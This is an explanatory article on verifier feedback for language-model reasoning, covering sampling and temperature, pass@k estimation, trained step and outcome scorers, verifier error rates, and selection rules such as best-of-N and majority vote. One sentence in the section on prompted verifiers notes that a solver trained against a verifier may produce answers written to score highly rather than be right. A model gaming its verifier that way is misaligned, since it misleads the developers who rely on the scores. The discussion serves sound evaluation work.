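# Training-free and training-based methods for improving language-model reasoning with verifier feedback

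## What a verifier is and where its feedback can go

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a mathematical or programming problem, it writes out reasoning and then an answer, which may be wrong. A verifier is any procedure that judges such an answer or a part of it. Examples include test suites, proof checkers, scoring models trained on marked solutions, and language models prompted to act as examiners. Verifiers are useful because some problems are much easier to check than to solve, although *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) points out that others can be harder to check than to solve.

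Researchers use the verifier's feedback in two broad ways. Training-free methods leave the solver, the model that produces the answers, unchanged and use the feedback to choose among its answers, direct a search or prompt a revision. Training-based methods use the feedback to change the solver so that it produces better answers to begin with. Published surveys draw the line between the two in different places, for reasons that depend on how a solver works.

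### How a solver writes an answer

A solver reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. A typical vocabulary contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). The solver starts from a prompt, which contains the problem and any instructions, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until it produces an end marker or reaches its length limit. In Barolo's example, a model might follow the words "The study found that" with "participants" at 8 per cent, "women" at 6 per cent and "men" at 5 per cent, with the rest of the probability spread over thousands of other tokens.

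A solver's weights are the millions or billions of numbers it uses to turn text into probabilities. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. A developer can therefore alter a solver's behaviour by changing its input text, which affects only the current answer, or by changing its weights, which affects every later answer.

A solver that always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) gives the same answer every time, and the text tends to be repetitive. Most systems instead draw the token at random according to the probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. If $z_v$ is the solver's raw score for token $v$, *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) gives the adjusted probability in this standard form:

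$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

Suppose a model is choosing among only three tokens, with raw scores 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.5, the first token's probability rises to 0.87 and the last token's falls to 0.02. At 2, the probabilities are closer together, at 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

Two samples from the same prompt differ because the solver draws each token at random, and small differences grow because each token affects the ones after it. An early choice between "add" and "multiply" can lead to two unrelated solutions. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a solver with a 3 per cent chance of drawing an implausible token at each step. Over 500 tokens, the chance of drawing at least one is $1-(1-0.03)^{500}$, which is practically 1. The paper goes too far for recent solvers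 when it argues that a single such token derails everything after it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn in training to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. Even so, one sample is a poor guide to what a solver can do.

### What a verifier judges

Outcome scoring gives one score to the finished answer, while step scoring rates each intermediate step, usually with a trained model called a process reward model. If such a model scores the four steps of a solution 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, a developer who wants to rank whole solutions has to reduce these to one number, commonly the product (0.19), the minimum (0.3) or the last score (0.8). The product and the minimum reflect the third step's low score, but the last score does not.

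Verdicts also differ in how much information they convey. *Search, Verify and Feedback* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) orders them from pass or fail, through numerical scores and rankings, to written criticism. It also separates verifiers that are programs from those that are models. A program gives the same verdict every time, but it can judge an answer only by its rules. Venktesh V and colleagues give the example of a rule that rejects a correct answer because it fails to match "2 hours" with "120 minutes". A model can recognize that differently worded answers are equivalent, but its verdict is less certain.

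Programs can also check steps within the reasoning. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a system that checks equations while the solver is still writing. Each check takes 22 to 25 milliseconds and doesn't call a second language model. Because the checks ignore context, they can reject a claim that holds only under the problem's assumptions. For example, they can reject $x^2 = x$, which is false in general, even when the problem has already established $x = 1$.

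### Pass@1 and pass@k

A solver's success rate depends on how many attempts it is allowed, because its samples differ. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Pass@k, also called coverage, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used both measures to test Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. Its benchmark, HumanEval, consists of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. On three of the problems shown in the paper, a single sample from Codex passed the tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average of these, 0.36, is pass@1 for the three problems. With ten independent samples, the chance of at least one success is nearly 1 on the first problem, 0.84 on the second and 0.05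 on the third, so pass@10 is 0.63. With a hundred samples, the chance on the hardest problem rises to 0.39 and pass@100 is 0.80.

In practice nobody knows these probabilities and one has to estimate them. Chen and colleagues drew $n = 200$ samples for each problem, counted the number $c$ that passed, and computed

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

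The fraction is the share of possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. If one of five samples is correct, four of the ten possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.4. The more obvious calculation, $1-(1-0.2)^2$, gives 0.36 and underestimates pass@2 on average.

Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the problems in the whole benchmark with one sample and 70.2 per cent with a hundred. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples is correct, so the second figure assumes a perfect judge who can find the correct one. Chen and colleagues measured how much depends on that judge using Codex-S, a further-trained version. It solved 37.7 per cent of the problems with a single sample. With a hundred samples, it solved 44.5 per cent when they chose the sample whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, and 77.5 per cent when they chose one that passed the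 tests. Most of the gain from repeated sampling therefore depended on having the tests.

Temperature also matters. For one of the smaller models, the best setting was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because pass@100 requires only one success among 100 attempts, which favours variety.

### One failed check, followed through

The HumanEval problem with the 17 per cent pass rate is to write a function that takes a list of integers and returns the sum of the odd elements in even positions, counting from zero. For the list [5, 8, 7, 1], the function should add 5 and 7 and return 12. Suppose a solver's program adds every odd number, regardless of position. It returns 13, and the test fails.

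The simplest response is to discard the program and sample another. Best-of-N sampling draws several answers and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. This works well at a pass rate of 17 per cent, since ten samples will usually include a correct program. It mostly wastes effort on the problem with a pass rate of 0.5 per cent, because each new sample starts from the same prompt and weights and uses no information from the earlier failure.

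A search procedure can use the failure to decide where to look next. The faulty program went wrong when the solver began to loop over the elements and ignored their positions. The search can lower its estimate of that branch, return to that choice and try a different step. However, tests cannot run on half a program, so the search needs step scoring to abandon a bad branch early. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes the trade-off between selecting among finished answers and steering the solver as it works. Selection keeps the answers varied but cannot lead the solver to a solution it would never have sampled. Steering can lead it to such a solution, but noisy scores may concentrate the search on a small set of wrong paths.

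The failure can also go into the prompt. A script adds that the function returned 13 for [5, 8, 7, 1] when the test expected 12, and asks for a corrected version. The weights are unchanged, but every token of the next attempt now depends on the error message, which should make a program that skips the odd positions more likely. Whether it does depends on how well the solver uses feedback.

Finally, a training procedure can use the feedback to change the solver's weights. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards the failed program and trains the solver to imitate the programs that passed. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raises the probability of the programs that passed relative to those that failed. This training is meant to help the solver on other problems, where nobody has to run this test again. Developers normally do it well before anyone uses the system. Test-time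 training instead updates the weights on the problem the solver is trying to answer.

These uses are compatible. *Catch It Where It Happens* feeds failed checks back to solvers without any training, and suggests that the successfully corrected solutions could serve as training examples.

### How the surveys sort the methods

*A Survey on Feedback-based Multi-step Reasoning for Large Language Models on Mathematics* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into training-based and training-free methods. The training-based methods use step-level feedback, outcome-level feedback or, in a few cases, both. Step-level scores can be combined to choose an answer (aggregation), used to guide a search, or used to improve either the solver or its draft (refinement). Outcome-level feedback can come from a discriminative scorer, which outputs a probability that the answer is right; a generative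 scorer, which is a language model that writes its verdict; or a fixed rule, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. The survey sorts training-free methods by the source of the judgment: a language model's written response, the raw scores it assigns to tokens, or an external tool such as a theorem prover.

It is hard to decide what counts as training. Wei and colleagues define training-free approaches as those that "do not train a model to evaluate each reasoning step". This definition concerns the scorer, not the solver, which leads to some odd groupings in their survey. Mindstar runs a tree search on an unaltered solver, but it is classed as training-based because its step scorer is a trained model. StepCo uses a trained scorer to mark each step of a draft, then prompts the solver to rewrite the steps that fall below a threshold. It is in the same branch as Step-DPO,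 which changes the solver's weights. TreeBoN searches with an off-the-shelf scorer and counts as training-free, although that scorer had to be trained too.

Sorting methods this way shows which ones depend on a trained scorer, which is useful to a team without the labelled examples and computing time to train one. But the label could mislead a team that can access a solver only through a company's interface and so can't change its weights. That team could pass over Mindstar, even though it could use it.

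*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) divides methods into two regimes, learning to reason and inference scaling, according to whether they change the solver's weights. Both seek the highest expected total reward from the verifier over the steps of a solution. Learning to reason adjusts the solver's weights, while inference scaling searches with a frozen model, often guided by a reward model. Mindstar clearly falls under inference scaling. Within each regime, the survey also distinguishes between a model working alone, a single agent that uses tools, and several agents that exchange messages. It also shows that the two regimes are closely related, since the branches of the tree of partial solutions that a search builds while answering a question can be labelled as good or bad and reused to train the solver.

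Guan and colleagues make the same division in their survey of "verifier engineering", their term for a cycle of search, verification and feedback. Training-based feedback changes the model's parameters through imitation, preferences between pairs of answers or reinforcement learning. Inference-based feedback leaves the parameters unchanged and can be verifier-guided or verifier-aware. In verifier-guided methods, the verdict selects or directs the output, but the solver never receives it. In verifier-aware methods, the verdict enters the solver's context, as in Self-Debug, where the solver receives the results of running a program and revises it. Discarding the program that returned 13 is verifier-guided, while quoting the 13 in the prompt is verifier-aware. The survey records whether the verifier itself needed training in a separate table, which avoids the confusion in Wei and colleagues'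 scheme. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) also distinguishes feedback that optimizes a model's parameters from feedback that optimizes its outputs.

The more recent *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies systems in use by whether they update their state, use extra computation, or do both. State includes prompts and external memory as well as weights, so a solver that keeps written notes on its past errors counts as updating its state even though its weights don't change. The survey excludes training done offline and added to the system later. Its scheme suits people who study adaptation during use, but it is less useful for choosing between sampling more answers and training the solver, because it leaves out most of the training.

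### Three questions

Much of the disagreement disappears if one asks three separate questions of any method.

1. Does the method change the solver's weights? If it does, someone needs access to them and the means to train, and the change will affect other tasks as well.
2. Did someone have to train the verifier? If so, there is a cost in labelled data, and the verifier may be unreliable on answers unlike those it learned from.
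3. Does the system need the verifier while it is in use? If so, a check must exist for the user's own problem, and every answer bears its cost.

A verifier that is available during training may not be available when the model is used. Chen and colleagues give the example of a code-completion tool whose users type a description and supply no tests. Best-of-N with a test suite can't be used there, but a solver trained with feedback from test suites can, because it needed tests only for the training problems.

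| Method | Solver's weights change? | Verifier trained? | Verifier needed in use? | Branch in Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over sampled answers | No | No verifier | No | None |
| Best-of-N with a trained outcome scorer | No | Yes | Yes | Training-based, outcome level |
| Tree search with a trained step scorer (Mindstar) | No | Yes | Yes | Training-based, step level |
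| Tree search with an off-the-shelf scorer (TreeBoN) | No | Yes, by others | Yes | Training-free, token scores |
| Voting among answers that a theorem prover accepts | No | No | Yes | Training-free, external tool |
| Revision prompted by a trained step scorer (StepCo) | No | Yes | Yes | Training-based, step level |
| Revision from program results (Self-Debug) | No | No | Yes | None |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on known answers | Yes | No | No | None |
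| RLVR with fixed rules (DeepSeek-R1) | Yes | No | No | Training-based, outcome level |
| Reinforcement learning with a trained step scorer | Yes | Yes | No | Training-based, step level |
| Test-time training | Yes | Either | Yes | None |

Mindstar and DeepSeek-R1 are both labeled "training-based" in the last column, although their answers to all three questions are opposite. From here on, "training-free" and "training-based" refer only to whether a method updates the solver's weights. Best-of-N is therefore training-free even if its scorer took a lot of compute to train, and test-time training is training-based even though it happens during answering.

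Training-free and training-based methods are now usually combined, because the leading models have already gone through RLVR before anyone adds a verifier to them. OpenAI states that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links a faster rise in benchmark scores since 2024 with reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning at the frontier laboratories. What a training-free method adds depends on the trained model it is applied to. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) compared such methods on eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters, including reasoning models, across four sets of problems and more than thirty billion generated tokens. No single method was best throughout, and the right choice depended on the type of model, the difficulty of the problem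 and the computing budget.

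## Measuring the verifier before relying on it

A verifier can pass a wrong answer (false acceptance) or fail a right one (false rejection), and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which mistake is more common. The balance depends on the kind of verifier and on what has to happen before the check can run. For instance, a proof checker almost never errs about a formal proof, but most solvers write their answers in ordinary language, which must first be translated into a formal one.

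### Proof checkers, tests and answer matching

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. A small trusted program checks each proof, and if it accepts one, the theorem follows as written. But the problem must first be translated into Lean. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) used one language model to translate each question and its proposed answer, another to compare the translation with the original, and a third to search for a proof. Of the answers this pipeline accepted, 84.5 per cent were right. They attribute the wrong ones to the translation and comparison stages, since a valid proof of a mistranslated theorem is still accepted.

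The pipeline also rejected 12 per cent of right answers. The translator produced a usable statement for 95.4 per cent of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, but for only 66.7 per cent of problems from the harder AIME 2025 contest. The prover can also run out of attempts. The pipeline accepted about 30 per cent of right answers with one attempt and nearly 90 per cent with sixteen. Lean can even reject a correct step over a name. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a step that correctly used the fact that $x-y$ divides $x^m-y^m$, but was rejected because it named the library's lemma in a form that the installed version did not accept.

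A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs, so it misses errors that appear only on other inputs. The faulty program described earlier, which added every odd number regardless of position, failed on [5, 8, 7, 1]. It would have passed on [5, 8, 7, 2], where both odd numbers are in even positions.

Answer matching, which compares the solver's final answer with a known one, works well for whole numbers but badly for almost anything else. *TinyV* (2025) traces most false rejections to differences in language, formatting and notation. *General-Reasoner* (2025) used a sample of 50,000 verdicts in which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged an answer correct. A rule-based matcher agreed with only 22.2 per cent of them, while a trained verifier agreed with 78.7 per cent. Gemini surely accepted some wrong answers, but probably too few to explain the gap. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports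 that the problem gets worse as solvers improve.

Matching can't detect bad reasoning behind a right answer either. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked people to read solutions whose final answers were right. For one solver trained only on final answers, 19.8 per cent of these solutions contained a mistake. The figure was 7.9 per cent if both readers had to find the mistake and 31.7 per cent if one was enough. Such mistakes would matter to a student reading the solution, though they may not matter to someone who needs only the number.

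### How developers train a scorer

A trained scorer can judge an answer when no test or answer key exists. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, set out the basic recipe using GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school problems. They fine-tuned a solver for two passes over the training problems, stopping there because its answers became less varied with more training. They then sampled 100 solutions per problem, labelled each by its final answer and trained a second model to predict the label. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $r$ is the predicted probability of a right answer, training minimizes

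$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[y\log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\right]$$

A score of 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Using this scorer to choose among 100 samples helped about as much as making the solver thirty times larger.

Like answer matching, these outcome labels count a solution as good even if it reached the right answer by luck. Scorers trained on them may still learn more than the labels contain. Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome-trained scorer's predictions agreed more closely with human judgments of the steps than with the outcome labels, though they caution that this may be specific to GSM8K.

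The direct remedy is to have people label the steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder competition set. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and training used only the labels up to the first mistake. To make the most of the annotators' time, the team showed them wrong solutions that the current scorer rated highly, since it must have scored at least one step in each incorrectly. In a simulation with a large scorer in place of the annotators, this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

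On 234 recent exam questions, with 100 samples per question, the step scorer picked a right answer 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for an outcome scorer and 61.3 per cent for a majority vote. The two scorers had different training data, but step labels also did better in a smaller comparison that trained both kinds of scorer on the same solutions. Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between the two on GSM8K. Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels, so step labels are probably worth collecting mainly for long, difficult solutions.

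In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotators with sampling. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a model complete it several times and counted how many completions reached the known answer. If three of eight do, the step's soft label is 3/8, and its hard label is 1 because at least one completion succeeded. At eight completions per step, labelling five intermediate steps takes 40 completions. With four completions per step, the hard labels agreed with human judgment on 86 per cent of 160 hand-checked steps. More completions made the hard labels less accurate, since a lucky recovery from a bad step became more likely.

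Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, object that this procedure measures whether a step is useful to the model completing it, not whether the step is correct. They are also wary of the human labels, because Lightman's annotators needed only 75 per cent agreement with reference labels to qualify, though that figure is a minimum for each annotator and not an estimate of the error rate. They instead generate planning puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a program can grade every move exactly, from 0 for an illegal move to 1 for an optimal one. Adding nearly a million of these graded moves to existing data improved scorers on mathematics and other reasoning.

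All these scorers output a number without explaining it. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, instead trained a model to write out its checking and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over $K$ separately sampled critiques $v_i$:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,v_i)$$

The verifier normally wrote 32 critiques of a solution and averaged their scores. In one example, two streaming services cost $10 each with a 20 per cent discount, and the solution gives the total as $8 instead of $16. A conventional scorer gave this solution 0.999, while the written critiques averaged 0.0015. The verifier raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73 to 93.4 per cent, and it also did better than a model prompted to judge without further training.

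A prompted model is the easiest verifier to set up and usually the least dependable. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports one that accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers on MATH500 and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones. Trained scorers can instead be too strict. AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of right ones. Accuracy on a fixed test set is also weak evidence of how well a verifier handles answers written to get a high score from it, which matters once a solver trains against it.

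### Estimating the error rates

Published rates like these are a poor substitute for measuring the verifier on the answers it will actually judge. A workable procedure is:

1. Choose problems like those the system will face, and sample answers from the solver at the settings it will use.
2. Label the answers by a more reliable method than the verifier, such as known answers or expert readers who don't see its verdicts. Have two people label some of them to see how often they disagree.
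3. Divide the number of wrong answers passed by the total number of wrong answers. This is the false acceptance rate. Divide the number of right answers failed by the total number of right answers to get the false rejection rate.
4. Repeat the calculation separately for easy and hard problems, using the solver's own success rate to sort them.
5. Record the time and money each check takes.

The answers used to measure a verifier must come from the current solver, because a verifier can become less useful after the solver is trained further. Wang and colleagues found that when choosing among one solver's answers on MATH500, their step scorer was 37.3 per cent accurate, compared with 35.1 per cent for a majority vote. After they trained that solver by reinforcement learning, the same scorer was 41.1 per cent accurate, compared with 42.3 per cent for the majority vote.

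In *Variation in Verification* (2025), model verifiers rejected more correct answers as problems got harder, but their ability to catch wrong answers showed no consistent trend. The verifiers often worked out their own answer to compare with the solver's. In 39.1 per cent of the false rejections on hard problems, the verifier had made a mistake in its own answer.

Even if the error rates stay the same, a pass means less on hard problems. Suppose a verifier passes 95 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones, and the solver is right 20 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, 190 of the 200 right ones pass, along with 40 of the 800 wrong ones. About 83 per cent of the passed answers are right. If the solver is right only 1 per cent of the time, 9.5 right answers pass on average along with 49.5 wrong ones, and only about 16 per cent of the passed answers are right. In general,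 for a success rate $p$, false acceptance rate $a$ and false rejection rate $b$,

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{passed})=\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)a}$$

Eliminating false rejections in the 1 per cent case would raise the figure only to 17 per cent. Getting back to 83 per cent would require a false acceptance rate of about 0.2 per cent. The same formula gives very different results for the two verifiers in *Checking the Checkers*:

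| Verifier | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Passed answers that are right, solver at 20% | Solver at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5% | 5% | 83% | 16% |
| Prompted model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 38% | 2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 88% | 23% |

AceMath's figures come from artificially corrupted answers, which may be easier to reject than a solver's natural mistakes.

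A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the false acceptance rate. If 10 of 200 wrong answers pass, the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 9 per cent. For the solver that is right 1 per cent of the time, this means that between about 10 and 24 per cent of passed answers are right. The wrong answers should also come from many problems, because a solver may repeat one convincing mistake, and a verifier that misses it once will probably miss it again.

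Precision, the share of passed answers that are right, therefore depends on both the verifier and the solver. In JURY-RL, precision was 84.5 per cent for the Lean pipeline and 75.9 per cent for a prompted model judge. Early in one training run, about half the answers sent for checking were right. At that rate, the figures imply that the Lean pipeline passed about 17 per cent of the wrong answers and the judge about 32 per cent.

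### What a check costs

Chen and colleagues also timed both verifiers. A training step on 128 questions took about 100 seconds without verification. They checked only the most common of eight sampled answers to each question, which added about 200 seconds with Lean and 80 seconds with the judge, a 72-billion-parameter model. That is roughly 1.6 seconds per answer with Lean and 0.6 with the judge when the checks run in bulk.

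The gap nearly closed on MATH500, where Lean took 324 seconds with up to 16 proof attempts per problem and the judge took 290 seconds with four votes. Allowing 64 attempts increased Lean's time to 656 seconds and its accuracy from 87.6 to 91.1 per cent, compared with 87.2 per cent for the judge. Each accuracy equals the rate at which the verifier accepted right answers, which would happen if the test contained no wrong ones, so these results can't show which verifier is less likely to accept a wrong answer.

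Two measures reduced the compute used for Lean during training. The prover stopped at its first successful proof, and the system stored each verdict to reuse if the same question and answer came up again. Storing verdicts helps a great deal when training repeats problems, but it would help little in a system whose users keep bringing new ones.

### Selecting or solving

A capable model used as a verifier may improve results simply because it can answer the question itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions about long videos, tests for this by running the verifier twice. In one run it sees the solver's eight sampled answers and picks one. In the other it answers the same questions without them. The difference in accuracy is the Selection Increment. The study reports it alongside the verifier's margin over a majority vote of the eight samples, with these results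 for three verifiers:

| Verifier and benchmark | Majority vote | Verifier alone | Verifier selecting | Selection Increment | Margin over vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision, Video-Holmes | 58.9% | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Video-Holmes | 58.9% | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 | +3.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1, Video-Holmes | 59.1% | 59.4% | 61.9% | +2.5 | +2.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.1, TempCompass | 79.2% | about 88% | 87.2% | −1.1 | +7.9 |

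Phi-3.5-Vision, a small open model, gained the most from seeing the candidates, but a simple vote would have done better. A large Selection Increment can therefore simply reflect a verifier that is weak at solving the problems itself. Muse beat the vote on TempCompass by nearly eight points, but it did slightly better when it answered without the candidates, so a large margin over the vote can simply reflect a strong solver.

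The study also applies a stricter rule, which gives no credit when the verifier chooses a correct option that none of the eight samples proposed. Under this rule, Muse's accuracy on TempCompass fell to 83.3 per cent, still ahead of the vote. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead on Video-Holmes shrank from 3.1 to 1.8 points and was no longer statistically significant. A weak verifier's choices can also depend on factors unrelated to the video. On another benchmark, Phi-3.5-Vision picked the first option up to 8 percentage points more often than that option was correct.

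The study recommends skipping the verifier when the vote is near its ceiling, since no verifier beat a vote that was more than about 87 per cent accurate. Below that level, it recommends using a clearly stronger model from a different family as the verifier. If that verifier still can't beat the vote, the developer should use either the vote or the verifier's own answers, whichever is more accurate. Following this advice does not guarantee a gain. On MLVU-Test, where the vote was about 73 per cent accurate, neither of the two strong verifiers significantly improved on it, and the study does not explain why. A trial on a few hundred labelled questions takes relatively little compute, because it needs only one extra run of the verifier with the candidates withheld.

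## Sampling many answers and selecting one

The simplest way to use a verifier without training the solver is to sample several answers and return one of them. This works with any solver that a developer can call repeatedly, and the calls can run in parallel. It fails if none of the samples is right, or if the selection rule picks a wrong one.

### Three selection rules

Suppose a solver produces $N$ samples for a problem. Sample $i$ ends in the final answer $a_i$, and a verifier gives it the score $r_i$. Majority vote, also called self-consistency, ignores the scores and returns the most common answer:

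$$\hat a_{\text{vote}}=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[a_i=a]$$

The term $\mathbf 1[a_i=a]$ is 1 if sample $i$ gives the answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. A verifier-weighted vote adds up scores instead of counting samples:

$$\hat a_{\text{weighted}}=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_i\,\mathbf 1[a_i=a]$$

Best-of-N returns the sample with the highest score:

$$\hat a_{\text{best}}=a_{i^*},\qquad i^*=\arg\max_i r_i$$

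These rules can give three different results for the same six samples:

| Final answer | Scores of the samples | Votes | Total score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 0.6, 0.5 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Majority vote returns 24, the weighted vote returns 30 and best-of-N returns 36. Best-of-N relies most on the verifier, since a single overrated sample is enough to make it return a wrong answer. In a weighted vote, several moderately scored samples can outweigh the overrated one.

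Both kinds of vote rely on a script to compare final answers, so the script must first convert equivalent answers such as "1/2" and "0.5" to the same form. Voting works poorly for programs because two correct programs are rarely identical. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it doesn't need answers to match. If the verifier only passes or fails answers, best-of-N returns any sample that passes. If none passes, the developer needs a fallback, such as a majority vote.

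As with Codex, sampling many answers can work better at a higher temperature than sampling one. Most of the experiments below used temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0. A developer can start in that range, try two or three settings on labelled problems, and compare the accuracy of the selected answers, because a temperature that makes single samples worse may still improve the final result.

### How far an exact verifier can take it

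An exact verifier passes every right answer and no wrong ones, so best-of-N succeeds whenever at least one sample is right. If each sample is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $N$ are wrong with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each sample is independently correct with probability $p=0.2$, 16 samples have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one correct answer. Reaching 95 per cent takes 14 samples at $p=0.2$ and 299 at $p=0.01$.

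This formula applies to a single problem. Coverage of a whole set is the average of $1-(1-p)^N$ over its problems, so it depends on how $p$ varies between them. If $p=0.2$ on every problem, 16 samples cover 97 per cent of the set. If half the problems have $p=0.4$ and half have $p=0$, the average pass@1 is still 20 per cent, but coverage can't exceed 50 per cent however many samples the solver draws. Sixteen samples add 77 percentage points in the first case and 30 in the second, so the average pass@1 doesn't determine the gain.

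Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that putting the average pass@1 into the formula overstates coverage whenever problems differ in difficulty. They calculate an average pass@1 of 27 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, using samples that Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) released with *Large Language Monkeys*. With that average, the formula predicts 99 per cent coverage after 16 samples, but the actual coverage was 82.9 per cent even after 100 samples.

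Hard problems also make coverage rise slowly. On any one problem, each sample reduces the chance of failure by the same factor, but the easy problems are soon solved and the remaining failures are mostly on hard ones. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failure after $N$ samples is $1/(N+1)$, so each halving of the failures takes about twice as many samples. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that coverage follows a power law of this kind exactly when the distribution of success rates follows a power law near zero. Whether a large $N$ is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on how many problems have a low but nonzero success rate.

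### Covering a problem and picking the right answer

Brown and colleagues found that repeated sampling can solve many more problems when a reliable check is available to select the correct answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with test suites, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent of the issues with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 per cent. The 56 per cent figure depends on having the benchmark's own tests to identify the successful attempts. With five attempts per issue, DeepSeek solved 29.6 per cent for a total of $10.80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 per cent with one attempt per issue for $51. These models and prices are long out of date.

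The same experiment had very different results on mathematics without an answer key. Brown and colleagues tried majority vote, best-of-N and a weighted vote on Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to MATH problems, using a trained scorer for the last two. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent, but the selection method that improved most went only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. The scorer was at least partly at fault. When the team read 105 correct solutions to the easier GSM8K problems, over 90 per cent had sound reasoning, even where correct answers were rare, so a better verifier would have had sound reasoning to detect.

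Majority vote levels off because, with more samples, it settles on the solver's most common answer, right or wrong. Suppose each sample has a 30 per cent chance of giving the right answer and a 40 per cent chance of giving one particular wrong answer. Sixteen samples will include the right answer 99.7 per cent of the time, but a large enough vote will almost always choose the wrong one. If the errors are scattered so that no wrong answer exceeds 10 per cent, a large enough vote will almost always choose the right one. Bay and Yearick drew 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on each MATH500 problem. Coverage reached 88 per cent, while the vote levelled off at 45 per cent after about 64 samples. The solver was right more than half the time on only 20 per cent of the problems, so over half of the vote's successes depended on the errors being scattered.

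A verifier should therefore help most when right answers are in the minority. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) tested this with 32 samples per problem from a small solver, counting only problems with both right and wrong samples. The verifier was a copy of the solver trained to reconstruct the reasoning from the question and answer, and it scored each sample by how likely its reasoning was given its answer. On GSM8K problems where right answers were in the minority, best-of-N was right 38.3 per cent of the time and the vote 19.3 per cent. Where they were in the majority, best-of-N was right 92.7 per cent of the time and the vote 99.7 per cent. Overall, the two were about equally accurate. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, best-of-N was right 96.9 per cent of the time and the vote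 75.3 per cent. However, a few lines of code can check a Countdown answer exactly, so the GSM8K result is a better guide to the verifier's practical value.

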